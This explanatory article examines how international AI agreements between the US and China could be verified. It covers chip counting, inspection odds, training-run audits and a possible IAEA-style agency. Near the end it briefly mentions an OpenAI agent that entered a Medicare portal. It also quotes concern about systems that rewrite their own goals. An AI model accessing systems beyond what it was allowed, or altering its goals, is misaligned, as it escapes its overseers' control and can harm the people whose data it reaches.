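Nobody appears to have confirmed that the U.S.-China AI dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, gave 27 November as the agreed date. In early December the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

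Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

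Bessent also said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Inspectors would find this very hard to check, because a missile launch looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the AI's advice or simply approved it.

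The part of the dialogue closest to inspection is a plan to compare methods of testing models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent described the plan in a November speech in New York and made no commitment there to slow AI development. Comparing methods doesn't require either country to let the other test a model. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreed list of duties would at least give a future inspector specific requirements to check.

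### What can the United Nations and the G20 do?

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI on 23 September. The Council can order inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto an order.

The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members summarise research for governments. The panel cannot demand access to a model or a data centre. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

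Britain has proposed common principles for advanced AI and could promote them in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Principles can lead to a treaty, but governments can sign them without letting anyone check whether they comply.

The two leading AI powers disagree about where to make rules. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that China wants the UN to play the central role (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as VOA reports. His plan for guardrails with Xi suggests he objects more to a worldwide regulator than to a deal between two governments.

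None of these arrangements provides for inspection: not the dialogue, the incident channel, the UN panel or the British principles.

### What would a verified agreement measure?

Most detailed proposals start with computing power, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Inspectors can estimate the largest model that a site could have trained:

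total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a treaty banned any training run above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training at 40% of its maximum speed. The middle column below shows how long a cheat would take to reach the limit.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time for an equally capable model two years later |
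|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 4 days |

At first, inspectors could almost ignore a site with 1,000 chips. As training methods improved, small sites would soon matter, and a treaty would have to lower its limit regularly to cover them. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it would fall to one-eighth in two years.

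Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre with 100,000 chips might be training a banned model or answering customers' questions, and the two activities use the same equipment.

#### The main proposals

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would stop the development of new frontier models by banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Countries would have to declare and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

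MIRI's proposal would also ban some research, because better methods would let a small, hidden group of chips do more. This ban is probably the hardest part to verify, because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, without any chips for inspectors to count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University's Martin School, examines a wider range of possible deals. It assumes that each country has excellent spies and a strong motive to cheat, but still concludes that governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need new equipment in data centres.

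*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If one failed, another might still detect cheating. But engineers have not yet built many of these devices or seriously tested them against attack. The Oxford and RAND papers share a co-author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

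The readiness column in the next table is a rough judgment.

| What a country would declare | How the other country would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power supply of large data centres | Satellite images, electricity records and visits | Ready now |
| Number and type of chips at each site | Counting, serial numbers and manufacturers' sales records | Mostly ready, but weak against smuggling |
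| Links between groups of chips | Inspecting cables, then monitoring traffic | Counting cables is possible now, but trusted monitors need development |
| Every large training run | Repeating random parts of the run | Needs research and trials on full-size models |
| What each chip has been doing | Secure records made by the chip itself | Years, because factories must make the chips and data centres must install them |
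| No banned research | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Possible now, but unreliable |

Links between chips are useful evidence because training a large model requires constant, heavy traffic among thousands of chips. A model answering customers can usually run on much smaller groups. If a treaty allowed only slow connections between those groups, a data centre could keep serving customers but would struggle to train a frontier model. The distinction has become less clear because labs now do more training by having a model attempt many tasks and learn from the results, which resembles ordinary use.

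Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The lab would save the model's weights at regular intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector would choose one interval at random, start from the saved weights and repeat that part of the training. If the result matched the next saved version, that part of the lab's account would be true. Chips would also occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they held. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest secret training.

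The inspector would need a computer that both countries trusted. That computer would have to allow for small rounding differences between machines, and it would handle some of the lab's most valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs of training might eventually avoid this, but so far researchers have tried them only on small parts of training.

Even a perfect inspection method would need a limit that both governments wanted. In his latest essay, Amodei calls for a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, replied that "development is paramount", according to the Free Press Journal. He would restrict only systems that might go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. An inspector would learn almost nothing about either risk from counting chips.

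Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### How likely would inspectors be to catch a cheat?

Suppose a country declares 50 data centres and hides a banned training project in one of them. Inspectors visit 10 randomly chosen sites each year and always recognise the violation if they visit that site. Their chance of finding it in the first year is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

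They have an 80% chance of missing it each year. The chance of missing it three years in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance of finding it within three years is about 49%.

These figures fall quickly if the assumptions are wrong.

| Where is the violation? | Found within one year | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| At a declared site, and inspectors always recognise it | 20% | 49% |
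| At a declared site, and inspectors recognise it 70% of the time | 14% | 36% |
| Equally likely to be at a declared or an undeclared site | 10% | 24% |
| At an undeclared site | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors could visit all 50 declared centres every week and never find the project if it is at an undeclared site. A government planning to cheat would know this, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic unless the treaty includes a way to look for hidden sites.

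Iraq also hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors. They regularly checked its declared nuclear material in the 1980s, but learned how large the secret programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Large data centres would be hard to hide. Including cooling, 100,000 H100s use roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, and satellites can detect the power lines, construction and waste heat. But 1,000 H100s use only about 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building.

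Sales records could help inspectors find small sites. If manufacturers had shipped a million chips to a country and it declared only 950,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 50,000. However, smuggled chips would not appear in the records, and American inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make.

Intelligence agencies might therefore contribute more than random visits. If they had a 30% chance of finding a hidden site each year, they would have a 66% chance of finding it within three years. The treaty would then have to allow inspections of suspected sites at short notice, and each government would have to accept that the other might misuse these inspections to look at a military base.

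The basic calculation also assumes that the violation continues all year, but a site with 100,000 chips could reach the 10^26 limit in 29 days. If inspectors spread their 10 visits evenly over the year, they would have less than a 2% chance of visiting the right site during those 29 days. Random visits would work much better if each site kept records that its owner couldn't alter, because an inspector who came in December could then see what the chips had done in March.

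### Does the world need a nuclear-style agency for AI?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI systems and require audits.

An international agency would save governments from each training their own inspectors, which matters in a field with only a few hundred specialists. It could also give smaller countries a role. Australia, for example, has little to offer in an exchange of inspections with the United States or China, but it could help govern an agency and read its reports. Staff from many countries might seem more neutral than American or Chinese officials, and they could keep working when relations between the two governments were bad.

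Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive, physical and difficult to make, so an agency could track them from the factory to the data centre.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about who would accept inspection. A close copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would require inspections in countries that have no frontier labs, while letting the United States and China decide how much to show inspectors. Brazil and India would be hard to persuade to accept those terms. Nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology in return, but AI companies already sell their models to most of the world, so a similar promise would be a weaker incentive.

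International oversight could also be too slow. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 17 years after his proposal. Technical limits on AI would need many revisions over a period that long, and a large membership would take longer to agree on each one. A UN advisory body considered an international AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend creating one at that stage.

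An agency could also be assigned to check the wrong things. An agency that checked training limits would have had no reason to look for the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal. Preventing such incidents would require access to companies' logs and staff, which American officials would oppose much more strongly than chip counts.

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's missile factories without a world agency, after agreeing on exactly what to measure. Washington and Beijing could more realistically begin by agreeing to exchange lists of large data centres and let each other visit a few. Both governments could then check the lists before letting anyone inspect the contents of the computers.
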